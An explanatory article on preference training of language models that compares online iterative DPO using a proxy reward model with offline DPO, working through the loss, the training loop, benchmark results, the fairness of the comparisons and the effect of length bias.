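# Online iterative DPO with a proxy reward model compared with offline DPO

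## What is online iterative DPO, and how does it differ from offline DPO?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, one marked better than the other. Offline DPO uses pairs fixed before training starts, while in online iterative DPO the model keeps writing new answers for comparison as it trains. Two overlapping research teams found that the online method worked much better, in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). In *RLHF Workflow*, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.3 on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark after three rounds of fresh answers, compared with 22.5 for a version trained on fixed pairs.

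A pre-trained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on example answers. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. The next stage, preference training, uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred (the chosen response) and the other as rejected. Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

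### The objective and the loss

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, most work in this area assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

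$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

The aim of training is a model $\pi$ whose responses earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. Formally, it should maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

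where the expectation runs over prompts and over the responses that $\pi$ itself writes. The second term is the penalty for drifting. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of drift. Without the penalty a model can collapse onto a few responses that happen to score well, or wander into territory where the reward estimates are no longer accurate.

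The older route to this objective, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two stages. Developers fit a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict human preference, and then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round the second stage. The objective has a known exact solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, that equation expresses the reward in terms of the model:

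$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference of two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one preference pair, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

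$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each logarithm measures how much more (or less) probable the response has become since training began, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives an implicit reward. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into a modelled probability that the judge prefers $y_w$, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

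Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Dong and colleagues used, and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one is 37% as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, so the modelled preference is σ(0.3) = 0.574 and the loss is −ln 0.574 = 0.554. This is a little better than at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, every margin is zero and every loss is 0.693. Because $\beta$ is small, the model has to move far from the reference to change the modelled preference much, and here a 20-fold shift in the relative odds of the two responses raises it only from 50% to 57%.

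Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of the chosen response and lowering the probability of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on how wrong the implicit reward is. In the example, the pair's weight is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, and it would shrink towards zero as the margin grew. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −3 and −6 would give the same margin and loss as +2 and −1, even though both responses would have become less likely and the lost probability would have gone to other responses that nobody had compared.

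### Who writes the responses, and who labels them

The DPO loss does not depend on where the two responses came from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, consider this an advantage because a developer can train on text that another model wrote. They also note a drawback, which is that no theorem guarantees that a lower loss brings a higher expected reward. Expected reward depends on the responses the model itself would write, while the loss averages over the pairs in the dataset.

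Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and people label them, so at least the first training step uses the model's own text. But Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to prefer reusing public datasets, whose responses often come from quite different models. A response is called on-policy if it was sampled from the model being trained or its latest checkpoint (a saved copy), and off-policy otherwise. Online iterative DPO uses the same loss formula but works in rounds. In each round, the latest model writes new responses, a judge ranks them, and the new pairs join the training data.

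Papers differ on what kind of judge makes training online. Xiong and colleagues call training online only if it can query the true judge, meaning people or whatever serves as ground truth in a simulation, about new responses. By that definition, a method that trains a reward model once and then uses it to label the language model's new samples is offline. They discuss such methods as pseudo-labelling, and they put the classic RLHF recipe in the same class whenever its reward model stays fixed, even though the language model keeps generating new text. Because human labels cost too much for an open-source project, Dong and colleagues replace the human judge with a proxy reward model trained on existing preference data, and they call the result online. The two papers share four authors, so the change in definition seems to be a matter of convenience rather than principle.

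| Training | Who writes the responses | Who labels them |
|---|---|---|
| Original DPO recipe (Rafailov and colleagues) | The SFT model, once, before training | People |
| Simulated experiment (Xiong and colleagues) | In the new rounds, the latest model and the SFT model, one response each | A gold reward model, consulted again in each round |
| Online iterative DPO (Dong and colleagues) | The latest model, in each round | A fixed proxy reward model |

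In the simulation, the 13-billion-parameter model UltraRM-13B served as the gold reward model, meaning its scores were treated as correct by definition. Xiong and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which UltraRM-13B again supplied the labels, but a GPT-4 model did the final evaluation. UltraRM-13B was in effect a proxy there, and they still called the method online. Another variant is online AI feedback, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current model writes two responses and a separate language model, prompted to act as annotator, picks the better one.

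This distinction affects what the result can prove, because a fixed proxy adds no human judgement beyond what was in its training data. Both teams guess that it may still help because judging generalises better than writing, so a reward model can usefully judge responses that a language model trained on the same comparisons would not have learned to produce. Xiong and colleagues still prefer fresh human labels to proxy labels, because a proxy becomes less reliable as the model's responses move further from the text the proxy was trained on.

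Online methods also differ in how often they refresh the model that generates responses. Lanchantin and colleagues rank training methods by the number of updates between refreshes. One update is fully online, an infinite number is offline, and they call settings such as 5, 10 or 100 semi-online. The first round of *RLHF Workflow*, by Dong and colleagues, makes two passes over 20,000 pairs with 128 pairs per update. That is about 310 updates before the model generates new responses, which puts the method well towards the offline end of the scale. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) likewise describes such batch-by-batch methods as, strictly speaking, "only partially online".

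### The training loop

Dong and colleagues began with the base version of Llama-3-8B, Meta's openly available 8-billion-parameter model, and did the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) themselves on public instruction datasets. The procedure starts from that SFT model and runs as follows.

1. Take 20,000 new prompts. Three rounds use 60,000 in all.
2. Have the current model write several responses to each prompt, half of them at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. Temperature controls randomness: at 0.7 the model keeps closer to its most probable words.
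3. Score every response with the proxy reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and discard the others. If the two are identical, drop the prompt.
5. Add the new pairs to those from all earlier rounds.
6. Run DPO for two epochs (two full passes over the data), starting from the last checkpoint and keeping the SFT model as the reference. Then return to step 1 with the updated model.

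In the first round, no earlier preference pairs exist, so the SFT model generates the responses. This round is close to the original DPO recipe, except that a proxy reward model replaces human judges. The main difference comes in rounds two and three, when the responses come from a model that has already had preference training.

The number of responses per prompt is uncertain. Dong and colleagues give it as 8 where they describe how they select pairs, and as 16 where they describe data generation. Eight responses at each temperature would explain both figures, but their algorithm splits the total between the two temperatures. The example commands in their public code guide, *online rlhf*, generate only 4. The number matters because the best and worst of 16 responses will usually differ more in score than the best and worst of 8, and because using 16 instead of 8 doubles the total generated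 over the three rounds from 480,000 responses to 960,000.

In step 5 of the written algorithm, each round trains on all pairs collected so far, but the actual runs may have used only the new pairs in each round. Dong and colleagues report that continuing from the last checkpoint, instead of restarting from the SFT model, halved their training time while using the same data in a different order. Training on all pairs so far would mean 20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 in total, whichever checkpoint each round started from. Training only on new pairs would require 60,000 in total, which fits the reported halving better.

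Pairing the best response with the worst is a form of exploration that takes little extra compute. Dong and colleagues want the two responses to differ as much as possible because they expect such pairs to be the most informative, and they connect the practice to a formal guarantee for an idealised version of the algorithm. The loop also keeps the SFT model as the reference throughout, so the penalty applies to the model's total distance from it. Some similar methods instead replace the reference with the latest checkpoint after every round. Xiong and colleagues object that this limits only the size of each step, so the steps can add up to any distance and the reward ends up dominating.

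### The proxy reward model

Dong and colleagues built the proxy reward model from a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is Meta's chat-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. The model card for the released reward model, sfairXC's *FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1*, confirms the base. They gave it an output layer that produces a single number instead of the next word, then trained it on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, raising the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The training loss is the DPO loss with an explicit score in place of the log-ratio.

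The 848,965 pairs came from ten open datasets, after cleaning removed roughly a tenth of the data, including comparisons whose two scores were too close to trust. UltraFeedback, a collection of responses by various language models, supplies 340,025 pairs. UltraInteract, which covers reasoning tasks, adds 161,927, and HH-RLHF, in which people compared answers by an early version of Anthropic's Claude, adds 115,396. People labelled four of the ten datasets, which contain only about 32% of the pairs. Dong and colleagues list GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 as the annotator for the others.

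Five of the six collections that supplied prompts for the training loop also appear among the ten datasets, so the proxy mostly scored responses to familiar kinds of prompt. Its scores should therefore be more reliable in this experiment than they would be on unfamiliar prompts. Dong and colleagues also trained a model that compares two responses side by side, and found it better on reasoning and about equal elsewhere. They preferred the single-score model for the loop because ranking eight responses takes eight scores, while comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons. A single score also makes it easier to subtract a penalty for length, which guards against the proxy's slight bias toward long answers.

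### The three chat benchmarks

The comparison between online and offline training rests largely on three tests of chat quality, all judged by a GPT-4 model. GPT-4 also labelled most of the proxy reward model's training pairs, so a model trained to score well on the proxy may be learning the judge's preferences.

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Preview, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, on 805 single-turn prompts. MT-Bench has questions in eight areas, each with a prepared follow-up, and its score is the average of the judge's marks from 1 to 10 over the two turns. Arena-Hard, which Dong and colleagues call Chat-Arena-Hard, is scored by win rate on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models.

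The AlpacaEval 2 figures at the top of this section are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected score is the average prediction with the effect of length removed, which estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. This correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the estimate can be inaccurate for a model that writes almost nothing but long answers, because the regression has almost no short answers to learn from. The MT-Bench and Arena-Hard scores in *RLHF Workflow* are not corrected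 for length.

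## How large was the gain, and was the comparison fair?

With an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model, online iterative DPO scored 8.8 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but the two training runs also differed in prompts, labels and training length. An earlier experiment on a 3B model was fairer because both methods had the same number of labels from the same judge. The online method did better there too, and a similar method using a proxy reward model achieved most of the same gain.

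### The controlled 3B experiment

Xiong and colleagues started with Open-LLaMA-3B-V2 and prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on that dataset's chosen responses and used it to generate two new responses to each prompt. They used UltraRM-13B, the gold reward model, to label the better response. Filtering left 77,000 preference pairs for training. They trained the SFT model, the common starting point, on a separate set of 20,000 examples.

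Offline DPO trained on all 77,000 pairs. The online run used the same number of labels over three rounds. The first round used 25,000 of the existing pairs, and the other two added 52,000 in total by collecting judgements on new responses. Each round started again from the SFT model and trained on every pair collected so far. Both methods used $\beta = 0.1$ and batches of 32 pairs.

The offline baseline was strong. Its pairs came from a model of the same size and family as the one being trained, so they were much closer to on-policy than a typical public dataset. Xiong and colleagues also used the gold reward model to pick the best offline checkpoint. Someone without access to that model might choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, but here that was usually not the one with the highest gold reward. The highest-reward checkpoint could come after two or three epochs.

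The table shows each model's average gold reward minus the SFT model's, on two sets of 5,000 test prompts. The first row is for a model that had further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. RSO and multi-step RSO, explained below, both use a proxy reward model.

| Method | Gold reward, HH-RLHF prompts | Gold reward, UltraFeedback prompts | GPT-4 verdicts against offline DPO, HH-RLHF prompts (win / loss / tie) |
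|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 0.27 | −0.21 | – |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | – |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 36 / 30 / 34 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 37 / 24 / 39 |
| Online iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 42 / 13 / 45 |

On the HH-RLHF prompts, the online model led offline DPO by 0.52 points and had a 67% win rate against it according to the gold reward model. The lead grew to 0.75 points on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset neither model had trained on.

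Since UltraRM-13B both labelled the training pairs and scored the results, a high score could partly reflect habits that this particular reward model scores highly. GPT-4's judgments are only a partly independent check, because UltraRM-13B was itself trained on data that GPT-4 had labelled. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the online model's answer 42 times and the offline model's 13 times, with 45 ties. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce such an uneven split less than one time in a thousand.

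A model can get higher reward by moving further from the reference model, here the SFT model, so Xiong and colleagues measured both reward and KL divergence every 400 training steps. At the same KL divergence, each online round produced higher reward than the round before. Online DPO also had higher reward than offline DPO at all four sampling temperatures they tried, from 0.2 to 1.0.

### Multi-step RSO and the proxy reward model

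The online run in this experiment could query the gold judge about its new responses, which online iterative DPO with a proxy reward model cannot do. Multi-step RSO is the closer test of the proxy method because it labels fresh samples with a reward model trained on the offline data, without querying the gold judge again.

RSO, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins by training a reward model on the offline pairs. The SFT model then writes several candidate responses to each prompt, and a random filter keeps the better ones more often. In theory, a candidate $y$ survives with probability

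$$\exp\left(-\frac{R(x) - r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R(x)$ is the highest reward that any response to the prompt could earn. The survivors are then distributed like responses from the best possible model under that reward, and DPO trains on pairs of them that the reward model has ranked. The trouble is that the filter can be far too strict. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response one point below the maximum survives with probability $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. With a limited number of candidates, the ones that RSO keeps may represent the target badly.

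Xiong and colleagues proposed multi-step RSO to avoid this problem. It starts with a large $\beta$, which requires only a small change from the SFT model, and trains a model on the resulting samples. It then samples from the new model with a smaller $\beta$. If 11 equal steps cover the same one-point gap, the chance of accepting a sample at each step is $e^{-10/11}$, or about 40%.

The actual runs used three steps of 25,000 prompts each, with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The filter kept two of every eight candidates and was much looser than the theory suggests. Xiong and colleagues list a coefficient of 3 in place of $\beta$ in the survival formula, so a response one point below the maximum would pass 72% of the time. So in practice multi-step RSO was close to online iterative DPO with a proxy reward model.

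The gold rewards on HH-RLHF prompts suggest that most of the 0.52-point gain over offline DPO came from repeated sampling with newer models. RSO, which used one round of proxy-labelled samples, scored 0.10 above offline DPO. Multi-step RSO, which repeated the sampling with newer models, added 0.34, and the online run, which used fresh gold labels, scored another 0.08 higher. Multi-step RSO therefore achieved about 85% of the online gain without further gold labels. This breakdown is approximate because the methods also differ in other ways, such as how they select the two responses for a pair.

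GPT-4's verdicts support the proxy result less strongly. Multi-step RSO won 37 comparisons against offline DPO and lost 24, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

### The 7B run

Xiong and colleagues next tried a stronger starting point, the Zephyr SFT model, which is a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 200,000 ChatGPT-generated dialogues. They ran three rounds of 20,000 comparisons each, using prompts from UltraFeedback. The current model generated eight responses per prompt, and UltraRM-13B ranked them. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 passed that of the offline DPO baseline in the second round and reached 24.17% after the third.

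The Zephyr project's developers trained the baseline with offline DPO on UltraFeedback. Dong and colleagues list the project's DPO model, Zephyr-7B-beta, at 13.1, which would put the gap at about 11 points. The two models share a starting point and a source of prompts, but the offline pairs contained responses from various other models, with labels from GPT-4 instead of UltraRM-13B.

In a further run, Xiong and colleagues used a stronger reward model, filtered the prompts heavily and added new prompts generated with GPT-4. These changes raised the online model's score by 10.6 points to 34.79%, a gain nearly as large as the gap between the online and offline models. The runs do not separate the effect of the reward model from that of the prompts, but either could easily distort a comparison if only one side had the better version.

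### The 8B results

Dong and colleagues compared three stages of their own Llama-3-8B model on the chat benchmarks.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Online iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |

Online iterative DPO beat offline DPO by 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.29 on MT-Bench and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. Offline DPO was a respectable baseline, and its scores were close to those of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which got 22.9, 8.16 and 20.6. Offline DPO also achieved more than half of the online method's improvement over the SFT model on every benchmark, including 16.8 of the 23.5 points on Arena-Hard.

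The two DPO models differed much less on academic benchmarks, which have fixed answers or automatic tests:

| Benchmark | Subject | SFT model | Offline DPO | Online iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
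| ARC | School science | 61.4 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| MBPP | Programming | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

The online model scored higher than the offline model on four benchmarks and lower on two, with no gap above 1.4 points. The 1.2-point difference on HumanEval amounts to two problems out of 164. It is unclear which of the two did better on TruthfulQA, because Dong and colleagues report 60.4 for the online model in their main results and 62.2 in a later table. Both DPO models clearly beat the SFT model on mathematics, TruthfulQA and science, but did slightly worse on programming.

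The extra gain from online training showed up mostly in how GPT-4 rated the model's conversation. Dong and colleagues attribute it partly to presentation. After online training, answers became more detailed and used more bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. When asked about gremolata, an Italian garnish, the offline model wrote a single paragraph. The online model listed the ingredients, then explained the proportions and when to add it to a dish. A reader may well prefer the second answer, but that preference is weak evidence that the online model knows more.

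### The revised AlpacaEval score

The reported AlpacaEval gain differs between versions of *RLHF Workflow*. In the first version, from May 2024, Dong and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 37.2 for the online model. The later version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reports 31.3. The offline baseline stayed at 22.5, so the reported gain fell from 14.7 points to 8.8.

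In the later version, Dong and colleagues explain that the model scores 37.2 under a different judge configuration, alpaca_eval_gpt4_turbo_fn, which they say agrees better with human evaluation. They also warn that GPT-based evaluation "highly depends on the configuration". They give only one score for the baseline and do not say which configuration produced it. The 8.8-point figure is better to quote because it comes from the corrected version, but it is a fair measure only if the same configuration produced both scores.

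Testing the released checkpoint would not settle the question. According to its model card, *LLaMA3 iterative DPO final*, it is closer to the paper's "concise version", which was trained with a length penalty, than to the model in the main results.

Dong and colleagues also had some choice over which online model to present. They say that more training or other starting checkpoints could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.84 and the Arena-Hard score to 35.7, but that performance on academic benchmarks would drop significantly. They chose their final model by having humans evaluate its answers to some randomly chosen prompts, so they did not simply report the highest score available. They describe no similar selection for the offline baseline, although they list extensive tuning of both offline and online training among the author contributions.

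### Sampling error

If each of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts counts as a simple win or loss, the standard error of a win rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{805}}$$

which gives about 1.6 points for the online model's 31.3 and 1.5 for the baseline's 22.5. Treating the two scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4.5 to 13.1. The true interval may well be narrower, because both models answered the same prompts and some prompts are harder for everyone. The length correction also makes this calculation approximate. Still, an 8.8-point gap is about four standard errors, too large to blame on the choice of prompts.

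For Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the same calculation gives a gap of 6.7 points, plus or minus about 5.4. The gap is in the same direction, but the evidence for it is weaker.

These margins account only for the choice of test prompts. Two training runs with identical settings can also score differently, because data order and sampled responses vary at random. Dong and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the size of that variation is unknown. The judge's configuration also adds uncertainty, since changing it moved the online model's score by 5.9 points, about two-thirds of the reported gap.

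### What differed between the 8B runs

The offline baseline trained for one epoch on Nectar, a public dataset in which GPT-4 ranked responses from various models. The online model trained for two epochs in each of three rounds, on 60,000 prompts from other collections. Both runs used batches of 128 pairs and the same peak learning rate. Dong and colleagues do not say how many Nectar pairs they used, so it is hard to compare the number of updates in the two runs.

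The labels differed even more. The online model learned indirectly from the ten datasets used to train the proxy reward model. Nectar is not among them, and the offline baseline used none of them. An offline model trained directly on those datasets might have scored higher than 22.5.

| | 3B comparison | 7B comparison | 8B comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Same for both methods | Same for both methods | Different |
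| Responses in the offline pairs | From a model close to the SFT model | From various models | From various models |
| Labels for offline DPO | UltraRM-13B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| Labels for online DPO | UltraRM-13B | UltraRM-13B | Proxy trained on ten datasets |

The 8B result thus compares two complete recipes. This helps a developer choose between them, but it does not isolate the effect of fresh sampling. Some of the 8.8-point gain could come from the prompts, the extra epochs or the information in the proxy reward model, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

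A better control would have the SFT model write responses to all 60,000 prompts before training, rank them with the same proxy, and train with DPO on those fixed pairs for the same number of updates. This would take few resources compared with the rest of the project. Any remaining gap would come from letting newer versions of the model write the responses. The closest existing comparison is between RSO and multi-step RSO in the 3B experiment, where both methods used proxy labels and repeated sampling raised the gold reward from 2.25 to 2.59.

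## How much of the gain comes from longer answers and the choice of reward model?

Longer answers do not explain the gain on AlpacaEval 2, where an online model trained to be concise beat offline DPO by a wider margin. They may explain the gain on Arena-Hard, which disappeared with the concise model. The choice of proxy reward model matters at least as much, since online iterative DPO with a different proxy did no better than offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

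### How the answers get longer

Even a slight bias towards length in the reward model is enough to start a feedback loop. In the first round, the reward model gives somewhat longer responses the top scores, and DPO makes them more probable. The second round samples from this wordier model, so the candidates are longer, and the reward model again tends to pick the longest. Offline DPO can learn the same bias from its pairs, but those pairs never get longer. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this compounding as a known problem of iterative training.

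The length bias probably starts in the preference data. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined a collection of 700,000 pairs that overlaps heavily with the proxy's training data, and found that chosen responses averaged 167 words and rejected ones 140. On Chatbot Arena, the answers human voters preferred averaged 192 words and the ones they rejected 160. The gap was wider in AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, where the averages were 325 and 239. Some of this preference for length is legitimate, since a longer answer may well be more helpful, but a reward model trained on such pairs can learn to reward length itself.

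Dong and colleagues had their SFT model write several responses to each of 2,000 prompts, then measured the correlation between length and reward. The average correlation was 0.19 for UltraRM-13B and 0.06 for their own proxy. They suggest that their proxy is less biased toward long responses partly because, in three of its training datasets, the chosen responses tend to be shorter than the rejected ones.

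The training loop magnifies the effect of even a small correlation between reward and length, such as the proxy's 0.06, because it pairs the best and worst of eight responses. If rewards and lengths are roughly normally distributed, the expected length gap between those two responses is 2.85 times the correlation, measured in standard deviations of length. That gives 0.17 standard deviations for the proxy and 0.54 for UltraRM-13B. With only two responses per prompt, the multiplier would be 1.13, so choosing from eight makes the gap about 2.5 times as large.

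### Length in the 3B and 7B runs

In the 3B experiment, the online model's average response length rose from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the reward gain. But offline DPO's responses averaged 241, so the final online model's responses were only 9% longer.

The other two methods in that experiment give better evidence that length was not the main cause. Multi-step RSO, the closer test of the proxy method, had an average response length of 240 and scored 0.44 points above offline DPO on gold reward. RSO produced the longest responses, averaging 275, but gained only 0.10 points.

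Length mattered more in the 7B run, where UltraRM-13B supplied the labels. The final model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 30.49% to 24.17% after correcting for length. The win rate of its offline baseline, Zephyr-7B-beta, rose from 10.71% to 12.69%, according to Chen, Liu and colleagues. On these figures, the correction shrinks the online model's lead from about 20 points to 11, so length contributed roughly two-fifths of the raw lead.

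### The length penalty

Dong and colleagues tested the role of length directly by subtracting a penalty from each reward before choosing the pairs:

$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of characters in the response and $\lambda$ is 0.001. Suppose one response scores 2.0 and has 1,500 characters, while another scores 1.8 and has 1,000. The penalty lowers their scores to 0.5 and 0.8, so the shorter response wins. To tie with a shorter response, one that is 1,000 characters longer must score a full point higher before the penalty, a gap equivalent to a 73% chance of being preferred. The DPO loss stays the same.

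The table compares the resulting models with the offline baseline. Lengths are averages over the Arena-Hard answers.

| Model | Average length | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | – | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Online, no penalty | 656 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| Online, with penalty | 382 | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Online, UltraRM-13B as proxy | 745 | 20.7 | 24.3 |

The length penalty shortened answers by 42% and widened the lead over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.8 points to 15.6, which is hard to explain if online training only makes answers longer. How much the penalty itself helped is less certain, because Dong and colleagues do not say which judge configuration produced the score of 38.1 for the model with the penalty. The model without it scores 37.2 under the alternative configuration. If the 38.1 also comes from that configuration, the penalty added less than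 a point.

The concise model also scored slightly higher on both programming benchmarks, rising from 64.6 to 66.5 on HumanEval and from 60.8 to 62.4 on MBPP, but its GSM8K mathematics score fell from 80.7 to 78.8.

With a fixed length penalty per character, the 6.7-point lead over offline DPO on Arena-Hard vanished. The most likely reason is that the judge had been favoring longer answers. Dong and colleagues lean towards this explanation and suggest that Arena-Hard needs a length-controlled version. But difficult technical questions sometimes need long answers, so the penalty may have removed useful content along with the padding.

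The comparison does not include the offline model's answer length, which would help to decide between these explanations. If the offline answers also averaged about 380, the two methods did equally well at equal length, and the original lead probably came from length. If they averaged about 650, the concise online model matched them with much shorter answers, which would be a real improvement. Length alone does not determine Arena-Hard scores, since the model trained with UltraRM-13B wrote the longest answers but scored 4.8 points below the online model trained with the original proxy.

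### Penalising length inside the loss

Without a length penalty, the feedback loop can make answers much longer than it did in these runs. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7B chat model for three rounds with a fixed proxy, Starling-RM-34B. By the third round, its AlpacaEval answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Preview's. When asked why the moon is visible during the day, a model with this problem produced a numbered list of explanations with bold headings, and one explanation wrongly stated that the moon is always in the daytime sky.

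Their remedy leaves the choice of winner alone and changes how much the model learns from each pair. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual DPO margin, length is in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $\alpha$ is 0.02. At the start of a round the margin is zero, because the latest checkpoint also serves as the reference model. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the length term adds 2, and the pair's weight in the update falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns about seven times as much from a short winner as from a long one.

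| Model | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | AlpacaEval 2 (raw) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| Offline DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Iterative DPO | 45.5 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Iterative DPO with length term | 50.5 | 50.3 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

Even the very wordy model beat offline DPO by 15.9 points after the length correction. Adding the length term raised that lead to 20.9 points and brought the average answer back to the length of GPT-4 Preview's. But neither iterative model beat offline DPO on Arena-Hard. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they fit with the result for the concise model of Dong and colleagues. Math performance also declined, with the GSM8K score falling from 73.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third.

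This comparison also removes some doubts about the earlier 8B result. The offline pairs, the prompts for the later rounds and the proxy's training data all came from Nectar, so the proxy added no preference data from other sources. Liu and colleagues found no significant gain from training offline DPO for more than one epoch. The offline baseline may still have been weak, because it used only the top two responses to each prompt, which are often close in quality.

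The size of the length penalty matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues ranked new responses from Zephyr-7B-beta using the model's own implicit reward, the log-ratio in the DPO loss. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. They then searched for the penalty that would make winners and losers equally long on average.

| Penalty | Average length | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) |
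|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.32 |
| Balanced | 2,109 | 18.88 |
| Twice the balanced value | 876 | 14.40 |

Without a penalty, training on fresh responses barely improved on the starting model's score of 12.69. Adding the balanced penalty produced a larger gain, but doubling the penalty removed most of that gain.

### Swapping the proxy reward model

Dong and colleagues also ran the online procedure with UltraRM-13B in place of their own proxy reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 10.6 points, more than the whole 8.8-point advantage of online training. The resulting model scored slightly below offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (20.7 against 22.5) and slightly above it on Arena-Hard (24.3 against 22.4), but both differences are within sampling error. So the advantage over offline DPO depends on both sampling new responses and labelling them with a good enough reward model.

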